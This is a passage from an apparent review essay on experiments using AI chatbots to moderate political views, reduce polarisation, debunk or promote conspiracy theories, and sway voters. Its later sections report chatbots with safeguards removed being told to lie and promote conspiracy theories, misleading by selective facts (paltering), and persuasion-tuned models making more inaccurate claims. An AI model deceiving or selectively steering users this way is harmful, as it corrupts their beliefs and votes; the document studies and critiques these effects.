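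The effects persisted only partly after a month and hardly spread to issues that participants had not discussed. Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025), in *DELIBERATION.IO*, designed the platform so that AI would prompt reflection while participants kept control of their answers. The experiments measured whether participants' views became more moderate, but not whether they became more accurate.

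### When explaining a view strengthens it

But questions can also make people's positions more extreme. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,243 Americans' opinions on immigration and tariffs. Some participants stated a position and then explained it to an AI interviewer, which asked follow-up questions about their reasons. When they answered the original questions again, their positions were slightly more extreme than those of people who had not explained themselves.

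The change was tiny, at 0.064 points for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs on seven-point scales. A single written question asking why people held their position had similar but less certain effects. The AI interviewer may therefore have mattered less than having people justify an answer they had already given. It was instructed to understand people's opinions, whereas the Stanford model was meant to make people examine their reasoning.

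The two sets of results may also be compatible because the Stanford results are about people who started with extreme positions, while Austin and colleagues averaged over everyone. Someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or become more moderate, but someone near the middle can also become more extreme.

Earlier research on explanation is similarly mixed. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that asking people to explain how a favoured policy would work made their positions more moderate, apparently because they discovered how little they understood. Crawford and Ruscio later reported that three close replications failed to reproduce the finding.

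### A chatbot told to look for contradictions

In street epistemology, one person asks another how they came to hold a belief and whether that is a reliable way to reach the truth. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a GPT-4 chatbot called Chip to do this, described in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. They instructed it in its system prompt to guide users gently towards "potential contradictions" in their beliefs. Chip asked people to clarify a conspiracy theory they believed, say where the belief came from, describe any doubts, and consider how they would treat evidence against it. It was not supposed to offer facts or opinions.

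The study had 2,036 participants. Some talked to the chatbot, Chip, while others wrote down either their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory or their reservations about it. Belief fell in all three groups, with no significant differences between them, so the chatbot had no clear advantage over writing. A fourth group wrote down their reservations about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and belief in those claims fell by about as much.

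No group simply rated the same claim twice. Meyer and colleagues selected claims that people had rated at 6 or more out of 10, and some of those ratings would probably have fallen on a second attempt anyway. Confidence in ordinary beliefs also fell. If reflection lowers confidence in whatever a person reflects on, it will lower confidence in true beliefs as well as false ones, making people less accurate about the true ones.

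The published sample conversations also show that a chatbot can miss an inconsistency. One participant agreed that the US Food and Drug Administration was hiding natural cures, but later said that the government was more to blame than the agency. Chip acknowledged the change, then moved on. In its closing summary, it repeated the original claim about the agency, and the participant accepted it.

Belief did not fall significantly among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies, or among those who said it was "extremely important" that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the second group were expressing confidence that they were already right, rather than a wish to find out whether they were.

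Questions alone therefore don't ensure accuracy. A model that has the correct answer can do better. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) found this in an experiment with 1,265 people. Participants rated political statements on a five-point scale, saw three responses from others, and could then revise their ratings. For some participants, one of the three responses came from a model that had the correct answer and tailored its message to their preferred news sources and style of argument.

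Participants who could follow the bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only human responses. About 70% of those with access to the bot followed it at least once, and they also tended to follow people with more accurate views. But the researchers had to tell the bot which statements were true, and a consistency checker is most attractive on questions where nobody can do that.

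### Considering the opposite

Psychologists had a simple remedy for one-sided reasoning long before chatbots. Kunda cited a 1984 experiment in which Lord, Lepper and Preston reduced bias in how people judged studies of the death penalty by asking them to imagine that the studies had found the opposite.

The technique is also a kind of consistency check, because it compares how a person treats a welcome result with how they would treat an unwelcome one from the same method. A chatbot could make the comparison more concrete by writing a version of the study with the result reversed and asking the user to evaluate it before seeing the original.

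Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested a related exercise, in which people argue against their own view. Such debates had reduced polarisation among students in classrooms. In the experiment, 527 Americans argued for or against their own position on a political issue, either by debating a GPT-5.1 chatbot that took the other side or by writing an essay alone.

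The researchers expected people to benefit more from arguing against themselves. But immediately afterwards, people who had defended their own view against the chatbot had moved further towards the other side (d = 0.20). Those who argued against themselves with the chatbot also reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who did so in an essay (d = 0.53), although the essay groups were small.

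Zhu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot interfered with the exercise by fluently arguing for a person's own view while they were trying to make the best case against it. The exercise worked better when the chatbot was collaborative instead of adversarial. Also, 17% of the people told to argue against their own view didn't do so.

The effects did not spread to three other issues, so participants showed little sign of having learned a general habit. People who had argued against themselves became slightly more inclined to take other perspectives over the next two weeks, but this came from an exploratory analysis, and a third of participants did not return. The practical lesson is that a chatbot meant to help people question their own views should have the user make the opposing case, and should avoid defending the user's side.

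### Who would run the check?

Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving into AI alignment research, argues that most people do not want to make the effort that all these methods require. He argues, as Kahan did, that agreeing with friends and family usually serves people better than being right about politics. They would gain little from spending ten more minutes on the evidence against their view, so they never develop the habit.

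In a discussion of whether AI agents could correct their own biases, someone asked Herd why a written instruction to consider the other side should work better for an AI agent than a note on a desk does for a person. Herd replied that a developer can program the check to run whenever a question is important enough, while a person has to care enough to keep doing it.

An assistant could check people's beliefs with the same reliability, by comparing a user's answers every time a disputed subject came up. But a developer can make an AI agent act on the result, whereas a person can ignore it or switch the tool off. Automation makes checking easier, but it doesn't change what people gain from agreeing with their group. The experiments provide little evidence about how many people would use such a tool voluntarily, because the participants had agreed to complete a task for a reward.

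Herd also thinks that much of the bias enters earlier, when people spend more time on evidence for conclusions they like. A consistency check cannot detect this. If Clara had read only favourable studies and answered 90%, 80% and 75%, the tool would have found nothing to correct. Herd proposes that AI agents examine the evidence against a favoured belief as thoroughly as the evidence for it, at least on important questions, because doing so takes more work. A tool that did this for Clara would have to find evidence and present it to her, and she would again have to decide whether to trust it.

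## Can AI bring political opponents closer together?

A consistency check leaves users to decide which of their beliefs to change. Other researchers have used chatbots for more specific goals, such as moving people towards the political middle or making them like their opponents more. As Anna and Ben's conversation about a carbon tax illustrated, achieving one of these does not guarantee the other.

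### Moving people towards the middle

In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much the next US administration should support Ukraine in its war with Russia, from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep support at its current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, treated 4 as the unpolarised answer and excluded anyone who chose it. The others could talk to GPT-4o for six minutes. For about half of them, the system prompt instructed the model to persuade them to choose 4, and included one set of arguments for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more.

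Walter reports that the chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points. In scale units, it brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than a control group, where the maximum distance from the midpoint was 3 points. Most people in the treatment group did not change their answer, while 32.8% moved towards the midpoint and 4.6% moved away. The average liberal went from 4.70 to 4.53 and the average conservative from 2.84 to 2.95, which narrowed the gap between them by 15%.

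About a month later, Walter invited the participants to what looked like an unrelated survey, and 70% took part. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports that the effect was weaker but still statistically significant. Participants had no obvious reason to connect the two surveys, so politeness towards the researcher is unlikely to explain the result.

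The control group makes the size of the effect harder to judge, because the estimate is the difference between the two groups. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its system prompt instructed it to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and more confident in them. If this had pushed people towards the extremes, part of the estimated effect would be polarisation caused by the control chatbot. But the control group barely moved, with 9.1% shifting towards the midpoint and 6.7% away from it, so the treatment group did become more moderate than it had been before the conversation.

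We don't know how people would have answered after a truly neutral conversation. Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, and people at the ends of the scale could only move inwards, so careless or uncertain second answers would tend to look like moderation. A chatbot that encouraged people to stick to their first answer may have prevented some of that drift, which would make the other chatbot look more effective than it was.

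A second experiment, in August 2025, compared the chatbot with two alternatives on whether to reduce immigration. Some participants talked to a person from the other side, who would earn $1 for changing the participant's mind. Others read a list of arguments, which the chatbot and the human persuaders could also use. Walter estimates that polarisation fell by roughly 10 percentage points in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. Distance from the midpoint fell by 0.14 points with AI, 0.10 with human persuaders and 0.24 with the text, though the fall with human persuaders was not statistically significant on its own. This experiment had no untreated group, so drift could account for part of each fall.

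The people who read the text saw arguments for both sides, much as the Stanford students had seen evidence for and against the death penalty, but they moved towards the middle rather than away from it. Conversation seems to have added little to the effect of the arguments. The AI conversations contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in the human ones, but people tended to move less when the chatbot used more arguments. Participants enjoyed the AI conversations most, but enjoyment did not predict a change of mind once Walter accounted for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source.

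In the experiments on the Trump shooting and Charlie Kirk's death, by contrast, a list of facts had much less effect than a conversation. One possible explanation is that people who believe a conspiracy theory often have unusual reasons that need individual answers, while most people have heard the same few arguments about immigration.

Merely discussing politics with a chatbot may not narrow the gap between parties. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which citizens give their opinions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it together. The polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations had no detectable effect (+0.03).

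### Arguing back, and being heard

Debating a chatbot can also moderate people. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the unexpected advantage of defending one's own view over arguing against it extended to feelings. Affective polarisation, measured as the difference between how people rated those who shared their view and those who opposed it, fell more among people who defended their own view (d = 0.21).

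One likely reason is that people who defend their view against a chatbot have to read and answer the other side's best arguments. People who defended their view in an essay moved less towards the other side than those who argued with the chatbot (d = 0.43). That comparison is less certain because only 58 people wrote essays of either kind.

Changes in position could explain only about 15% of the advantage in warmth toward opponents. People who defended their view against the chatbot may have warmed to their opponents mainly for other reasons, such as finding the opposing case more reasonable than they had assumed.

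A chatbot's tone seems to affect people's feelings more than their positions. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans. In the political conversations, GPT-4o-mini argued against the participant's view on whichever of four issues they held the most extreme view on. One version argued bluntly, while the other hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

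Both styles of argument made people's positions less extreme than the control group's, by almost the same amount (d = 0.28 for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 for the one that listened). Only the listening chatbot made people warmer towards those who disagreed with them (d = 0.23 on a feelings thermometer). The two chatbots differed by 0.55 on this measure, which implies that the blunt one left people colder towards their opponents than the control chat about firefighters did, even though it made their positions less extreme.

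In the first experiment, Hruschka and Appel also tested a chatbot that hedged and acknowledged the participant's points but asked no questions. It did not significantly outperform the control. Participants who talked to the listening chatbot were more willing to talk to a human opponent than those who talked to the blunt one (d = 0.29), and they wrote more receptively during the conversation. But when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different subject, they were no more receptive than the other participants. Hruschka and Appel took all these measurements immediately after the conversation.

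### Warmer towards opponents or cooler towards allies

In ordinary political conversations, opponents usually disagree and allies usually agree, so it is hard to tell whether people react to who is speaking or to what they say. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to separate the two. In their study, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue that mattered to them and discussed it with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed with the participant.

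Talking to an opponent who agreed or an ally who disagreed was expected to have the largest effects, because these combinations are surprising, whereas a Republican who hears a Democrat disagree learns nothing new about Democrats. Compared with talking to an ally who agreed, talking to an opponent who agreed reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points on a 100-point scale, or 11% of its starting level. Talking to an ally who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, or 7%. Participants' own positions did not measurably change in any condition.

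The two reductions came about differently. People who met an agreeing opponent became about 4 points warmer towards the other party and 1 point cooler towards their own. People who met a disagreeing ally mainly became cooler towards their own party, by about 2 points. Either change narrows the gap between the two ratings. If someone rates their own party at 70 and the other at 22, the gap falls from 48 to 44 whether they raise the second rating to 26 or lower the first to 66. The gap can therefore shrink without anyone liking the other party more, and it would be zero for someone who despised both parties equally.

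Perceived polarisation fell too, by 19% after a conversation with an agreeing opponent and 9% after one with a disagreeing ally. People's perceptions did not necessarily become more accurate, because the agreeing opponent agreed with whatever the participant believed, even if hardly anyone in the opposing party would.

A disagreeing opponent also appeared to reduce affective polarisation, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared among participants who correctly recognised the chatbot's position. Among Republicans, only the agreeing opponent had a significant effect. All these figures are relative to people who had just heard an ally agree with them, which may itself have increased polarisation slightly.

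At least four weeks later, the only remaining effect was that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw a larger distance between their own position and their party's. Participants had also found the surprising conversations less satisfying than hearing an ally agree, and were less willing to have similar ones in future.

### Meeting a typical opponent

A chatbot that speaks as a typical member of the other party, rather than an unusually agreeable one, could correct false ideas about what that party thinks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in five studies with 3,960 American partisans.

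They first measured how much people wanted to avoid such conversations. Participants repeatedly chose between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and thinking about their own death for some amount of time. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the partner was human, and 5.06 minutes if it was an AI.

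In another study, 500 people guessed what the other party thought about buying environmentally friendly products, then talked to a chatbot for ten minutes and guessed again. Democrats initially believed that the average Republican opposed such products, but the average Republican mildly favoured them. After the conversation, participants' guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, with most of the gain among Democrats. Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100.

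Both chatbots were more extreme than the real partisans they represented. The one playing a Republican scored 3.08 on the environmental scale, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. It still helped because most Democrats' guesses had been even further from the truth. This study had no control group, so the evidence for a gain in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the effects on warmth, which the researchers also tested in randomised experiments.

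In one of those experiments, Democrats who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among those who had chatted about cats and dogs or played a video game. The Democrats' hostility seems to have rested partly on mistaken beliefs, because a few minutes of contrary information should have had less effect if they had been strongly motivated to think badly of Republicans.

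Human conversations about political disagreements have not reliably had this effect. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a study by Santoro and Broockman in which opponents became less hostile after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after discussing their disagreements. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can listen to a chatbot's reasons because they do not fear that it will judge them.

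Talking to the chatbot may also make people more willing to talk to human opponents. After five minutes with it, 67% of participants chose a real conversation with someone from the other party over three minutes of thinking about death, compared with 61% of the control group. Kim and colleagues found lower willingness to talk, but their comparison group had just enjoyed a conversation with an agreeable ally. Their participants also only stated a preference, whereas participants in the first study had to carry out their choice.

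### AI as a go-between

The chatbots described so far take one side of the conversation, but an AI system can also help people talk to each other. In Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the sociologist Christopher Bail describes an experiment that paired supporters and opponents of gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested more constructive ways for one person to phrase messages before sending them. The suggestions increased democratic reciprocity, the willingness to let opponents express and promote their views. The increase was clearest in the partner who received the rephrased messages. This fits Hruschka and Appel's finding that feeling heard makes people warmer towards their opponents.

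Researchers at Google DeepMind built a more ambitious mediator, the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced it and reports results from 5,734 participants. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that might express their common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election using these rankings.

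Suppose a group of five has three draft statements, one for lowering the voting age, one for keeping it as it is and one for trying the change in local elections first. The system predicts that two members would rank lowering it first, two would rank keeping it first, and one would rank the trial first, while everyone else would rank the trial second. The trial would beat each of the other statements three to two in a head-to-head vote, so it wins even though only one member would rank it first. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner and vote again on revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes.

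*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest majority, but the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took minutes. Groups became less divided after the mediated discussion, but people who only shared their opinions with each other did not. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that its revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight.

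Later projects have tried to reduce the work this demands of participants, who still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could involve many more people, but an agreement between representatives does not by itself change the beliefs of the people they represent, who may never read the arguments. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports two experiments in which language models rewrote news to make it more acceptable to the other side. The rewriting made readers more receptive, but by less than the models had predicted, so a publisher could not rely on a model's estimate of its own success.

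People must also be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI mediator could therefore produce fair statements for a group that many AI sceptics had chosen not to join.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

The effects on individuals are mostly small to medium, and the effects on feelings have usually faded by the time researchers ask again:

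| Experiment | Outcome | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, Ukraine | Distance from the midpoint | 0.39 points closer on a 7-point scale (d ≈ 0.42) | Weaker but significant after a month |
| Walter, immigration | Distance from the midpoint | 0.14 points closer with AI, 0.24 with text | Not measured |
| Hruschka and Appel, listening chatbot | Extremity of position | d = 0.27 | Not measured |
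| Hruschka and Appel, listening chatbot | Warmth towards opponents | d = 0.23 | Not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues, own side against opposite side | Affective polarisation | d = 0.21 | Reduction gone after two weeks |
| Kim and colleagues, agreeing opponent | Affective polarisation | 5.3 points lower (11%) | Gone after a month |
| Kim and colleagues, disagreeing ally | Affective polarisation | 3.1 points lower (7%) | Gone after a month |
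| Lira Luttges and colleagues, five-minute chat | Warmth towards the other party | 9.8 points higher (d = 0.46) | 1.0 point after a week (d = 0.05, not significant) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each effect depends on what the comparison group did. For example, Walter's control chatbot encouraged people to keep their views, while Lira Luttges and colleagues' control chatbot talked about cats and dogs. Zhu and colleagues' second session also covered a new issue, so the rebound shows that warmth did not carry over to new opponents, not that people stopped liking the original ones.

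Changed positions may last longer than changed feelings. Walter's participants had learned specific facts about Ukraine that they could remember a month later, whereas a week of ordinary political news could weaken the effects of Lira Luttges and colleagues' chatbot. But the evidence for lasting changes in position comes mainly from Walter's experiment and from the Socratic dialogues, whose effects only partly persisted.

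Several of these researchers suggest that repeated conversations might produce lasting change, and a chatbot is easy to consult again. Lira Luttges and colleagues combined data from two of their studies and found a small effect remaining after a week (d = 0.12), concentrated among the more extreme partisans. It is unknown whether such effects would accumulate. People would also have to keep coming back, but Kim and colleagues' participants preferred an ally who agreed with them.

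### Is the midpoint a defensible target?

Walter defends the midpoint as a practical choice. Many people agree that polarisation should fall but disagree about which position everyone should move to, and the centre of the scale is at least a neutral reference point. Before he excluded the participants who chose the midpoint, it was also the most common answer.

Distance from the midpoint of a scale is a reasonable measure of extremity, but the midpoint is harder to defend as a goal for persuasion because it depends on how researchers write the scale. On Ukraine, the midpoint meant continuing the current policy, so if the government had doubled its aid the week before the survey, the same answer would have meant twice as much aid, without any new argument for it. On immigration, the midpoint was "In between" agreeing and disagreeing with a reduction, which is not a policy.

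A chatbot that aims for the midpoint must also argue in different directions depending on which side a person starts on. For people who wanted less aid to Ukraine, Walter's list of arguments included the point that US aid came to about 0.35% of GDP. For those who wanted more, it included the point that the United States had already provided about $175 billion. Both arguments had passed a fact-check, but a person who hears only one gets a selective account of the cost. They may become more moderate without understanding the issue better or weighing evidence with less bias.

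Moderation would sometimes be the wrong result, even if the chatbot achieved it fairly. Hruschka and Appel argue that it is not a worthwhile goal when one side's position is racist or otherwise opposed to democratic principles, since a group demanding equal rights should not have to compromise with its opponents. They chose issues such as energy policy and the federal budget to avoid this problem. A company or government that used such a chatbot would have to make a political decision about which issues were suitable.

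*DeliberationBench* suggests a different standard, comparing the changes in opinion a model produces with those that follow informed discussion among citizens. Such discussions can move people away from the middle as well as towards it. The Habermas Machine looks for a statement that participants will endorse, so they decide where they end up. But it still aims for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an objection from the critic Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. People may understand each other perfectly and still have good reasons to disagree.

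Correcting what people believe about their opponents is easier to justify than changing people's own positions, because surveys can establish what each party's members think. An accurate chatbot would sometimes have to report that the other side is further from the user's views than the user had hoped. It would also need better information than Lira Luttges and colleagues' two chatbots had, since both exaggerated the views of the party they represented. Republicans in that study gained much less accuracy than Democrats because their initial guesses about the other party were closer to the truth.

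## Does changing minds mean that people reason better?

Walter's chatbot moved people towards the middle of the scale on aid to Ukraine, but he could have chosen a different target. If a chatbot can move people towards whatever its operator chooses, an experiment in which it moves them towards the truth shows that it is persuasive and that its operator chose an accurate target, but not that it reduces motivated reasoning. A person who drops a conspiracy theory after talking to one chatbot, then returns to it after talking to another, has changed their mind twice without necessarily reasoning any better.

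### The same method in reverse

In 2026, Costello and colleagues reversed the debunking experiments to study how chatbots can promote conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. They chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The researchers allowed the chatbot to lie in all but one experiment.

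The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, with no significant difference between the sizes of the two changes. Participants started at about 55%, so the average changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.8 in favour of the theory and 1.6 against it. Participants gave similar weight to the arguments on each side, although an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

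Participants also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. They judged it no more biased than the debunking one. The only sign of an advantage for the truth was that very large changes in belief, of at least 40 points, were more common in debunking conversations (16%) than in promoting ones (7%).

Three of the experiments compared versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models with their usual safeguards:

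| Chatbot | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, without making it much less effective at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, the model did not advocate it at all, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did advocate the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, known as paltering, which would not be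 caught by checking each statement separately.

A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite being instructed to promote them, so belief in them fell by 14.0 points. In that case, participants were protected by the model's behaviour rather than by their own ability to recognise a bad argument.

After the first experiment, a chatbot told people in the promoting group that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The damage was reversible, at least when the correction came immediately and from a system that could identify the false claims. But this also means that the same people were persuaded by two opposite arguments in a single session.

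Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing something that might be false. They may have had doubts that the belief scale did not capture, or they may have worried about looking foolish.

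AI can also mislead people who stand to lose money by getting answers wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A partner, who was a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The researchers warned them that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Good judgment doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who already knew an answer would have chosen it anyway. People paired with Claude were more accurate than those who took the quiz alone when Claude argued for right answers, and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

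### Persuasion in elections and policy debates

Chatbots can push people in either direction on ordinary political choices as well as on conspiracy theories. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot argued for a candidate in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate than among those who already supported that candidate.

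In Canada and Poland, a chatbot arguing for the candidate people liked less moved them by roughly 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Few American participants changed how they planned to vote. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose.

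Lin and colleagues found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of successful persuasion. They had told the models to stick to facts, and most of the claims they checked were accurate. But models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied. Two voters who listened equally carefully to opposing chatbots would therefore have received information of different quality.

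Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied the same mechanism on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to assess more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The models were most persuasive when they made the largest number of checkable claims. The number of these claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one percentage point.

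Although 81% of claims were rated more accurate than not, changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers asked a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments, told Science News that a model that has to supply enough facts will "run out of good ones".

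False claims did not seem to make the arguments more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An instruction to be truthful did, however, weaken the promotion of conspiracy theories. The results probably differ because most policy questions have real facts on both sides, so an advocate does not need to invent any, while there is much less true evidence that, for example, the Moon landings were faked.

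It is less clear how much the conversation itself matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, whereas Walter found no advantage over a list of arguments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than a generic message. AI has also become more persuasive, as the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) indicates.

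### Is it unreasonable to be persuaded?

One reply to the objection is that these people responded reasonably, because they heard what seemed to be relevant facts and changed their minds accordingly. Nobody can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation, and someone who refused to believe anything they had not checked would learn very little. On this view, any fault lies in the accuracy of the claims, not in how people reasoned about them.

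There is good evidence that people respond to what a model says and not only to how fluently it says it. Debunking was much less effective when the model could not present evidence. In Goel (2025), *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Democrats and Republicans discussed a false or unsupported belief with GPT-4o, and 29% switched to a more accurate position. Telling participants that they were talking to ChatGPT did not make the conversation more persuasive, so they were probably not deferring to AI as such. Goel notes that if the content persuades people, the same method could spread falsehoods just as easily.

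A reasonable listener would also ask why the chatbot is presenting these particular facts. An argument is weaker evidence if its source would probably have made it even if the conclusion were false, as with the fact-checkers whom the Republican voter expected to favour Democrats. In the extreme case, suppose Maya is certain that an adviser works for the manufacturer of a new drug and would call the drug safe even if it were not. The adviser's verdict that the drug is safe should not change her confidence at all.

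She could still learn something from the quality of the argument, provided that the adviser would have had a harder time defending an unsafe drug. When GPT-4o could lie, it was about as convincing on either side, so a convincing case was weak evidence that a theory was true. The truthfulness instruction made it less convincing on the side that was usually wrong, so a convincing case became better evidence.

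Participants in the conspiracy experiments did not know that the chatbot might be lying to them, so it would be harsh to call them irrational. People also make some allowance for bias when they know about it. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants were warned that it favoured the other party. These results show that people respond to apparent evidence, which is better than ignoring it, but they do not show that a conversation with an AI makes people better at judging evidence. To find that out, researchers have to measure whether people can tell true claims from false ones, and whether they can still do so on a new subject without the AI.

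### Telling true from false

A common measure is discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones scores 30 points. If a chatbot makes them more suspicious of all headlines, so that they believe 40% of true ones and 10% of false ones, they will believe less misinformation but still score 30.

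DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) reported an early, discouraging result in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Fact-checks written by people improved discernment by 18 points. Fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5 did not improve it, and the estimated fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, belief in the headline dropped by about 13 points. When its verdict on a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by about 9 points.

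The model's errors probably explain much of this. ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labelled four true headlines false and gave an unsure answer for the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as a mistake.

Yet that figure understates how informative its answers were. Of the 15 headlines it was unsure about, 13 were true. A reader who treated "unsure" as "probably true" and otherwise accepted its verdicts would have judged 34 of the 40 headlines (85%) correctly. Readers could not have learned this pattern, because they never found out which headlines were true.

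Later systems have done better. The fact-checking chatbots built by He and colleagues, which could search the web, usually judged both true and false headlines correctly. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, people at every level of education checked claims more accurately with GPT-4o's help than alone. On claims from before the model's training cut-off, people using it were right 79–85% of the time, depending on their education, while the model alone was right 78% of the time. They may have added some judgment instead of just copying its answers.

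These gains depend on the chatbot being right, so it matters whether people notice when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions with a chatbot, on subjects such as physics and probability. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people on the fifth.

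When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Arguing for the truth gave a chatbot an advantage only when people were already confident in their answer. Talking to the chatbot had not taught them to recognise a bad argument. Seeing the correct answers was what helped, as in the experiments where partisans learned which sources to trust.

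### When the AI is gone

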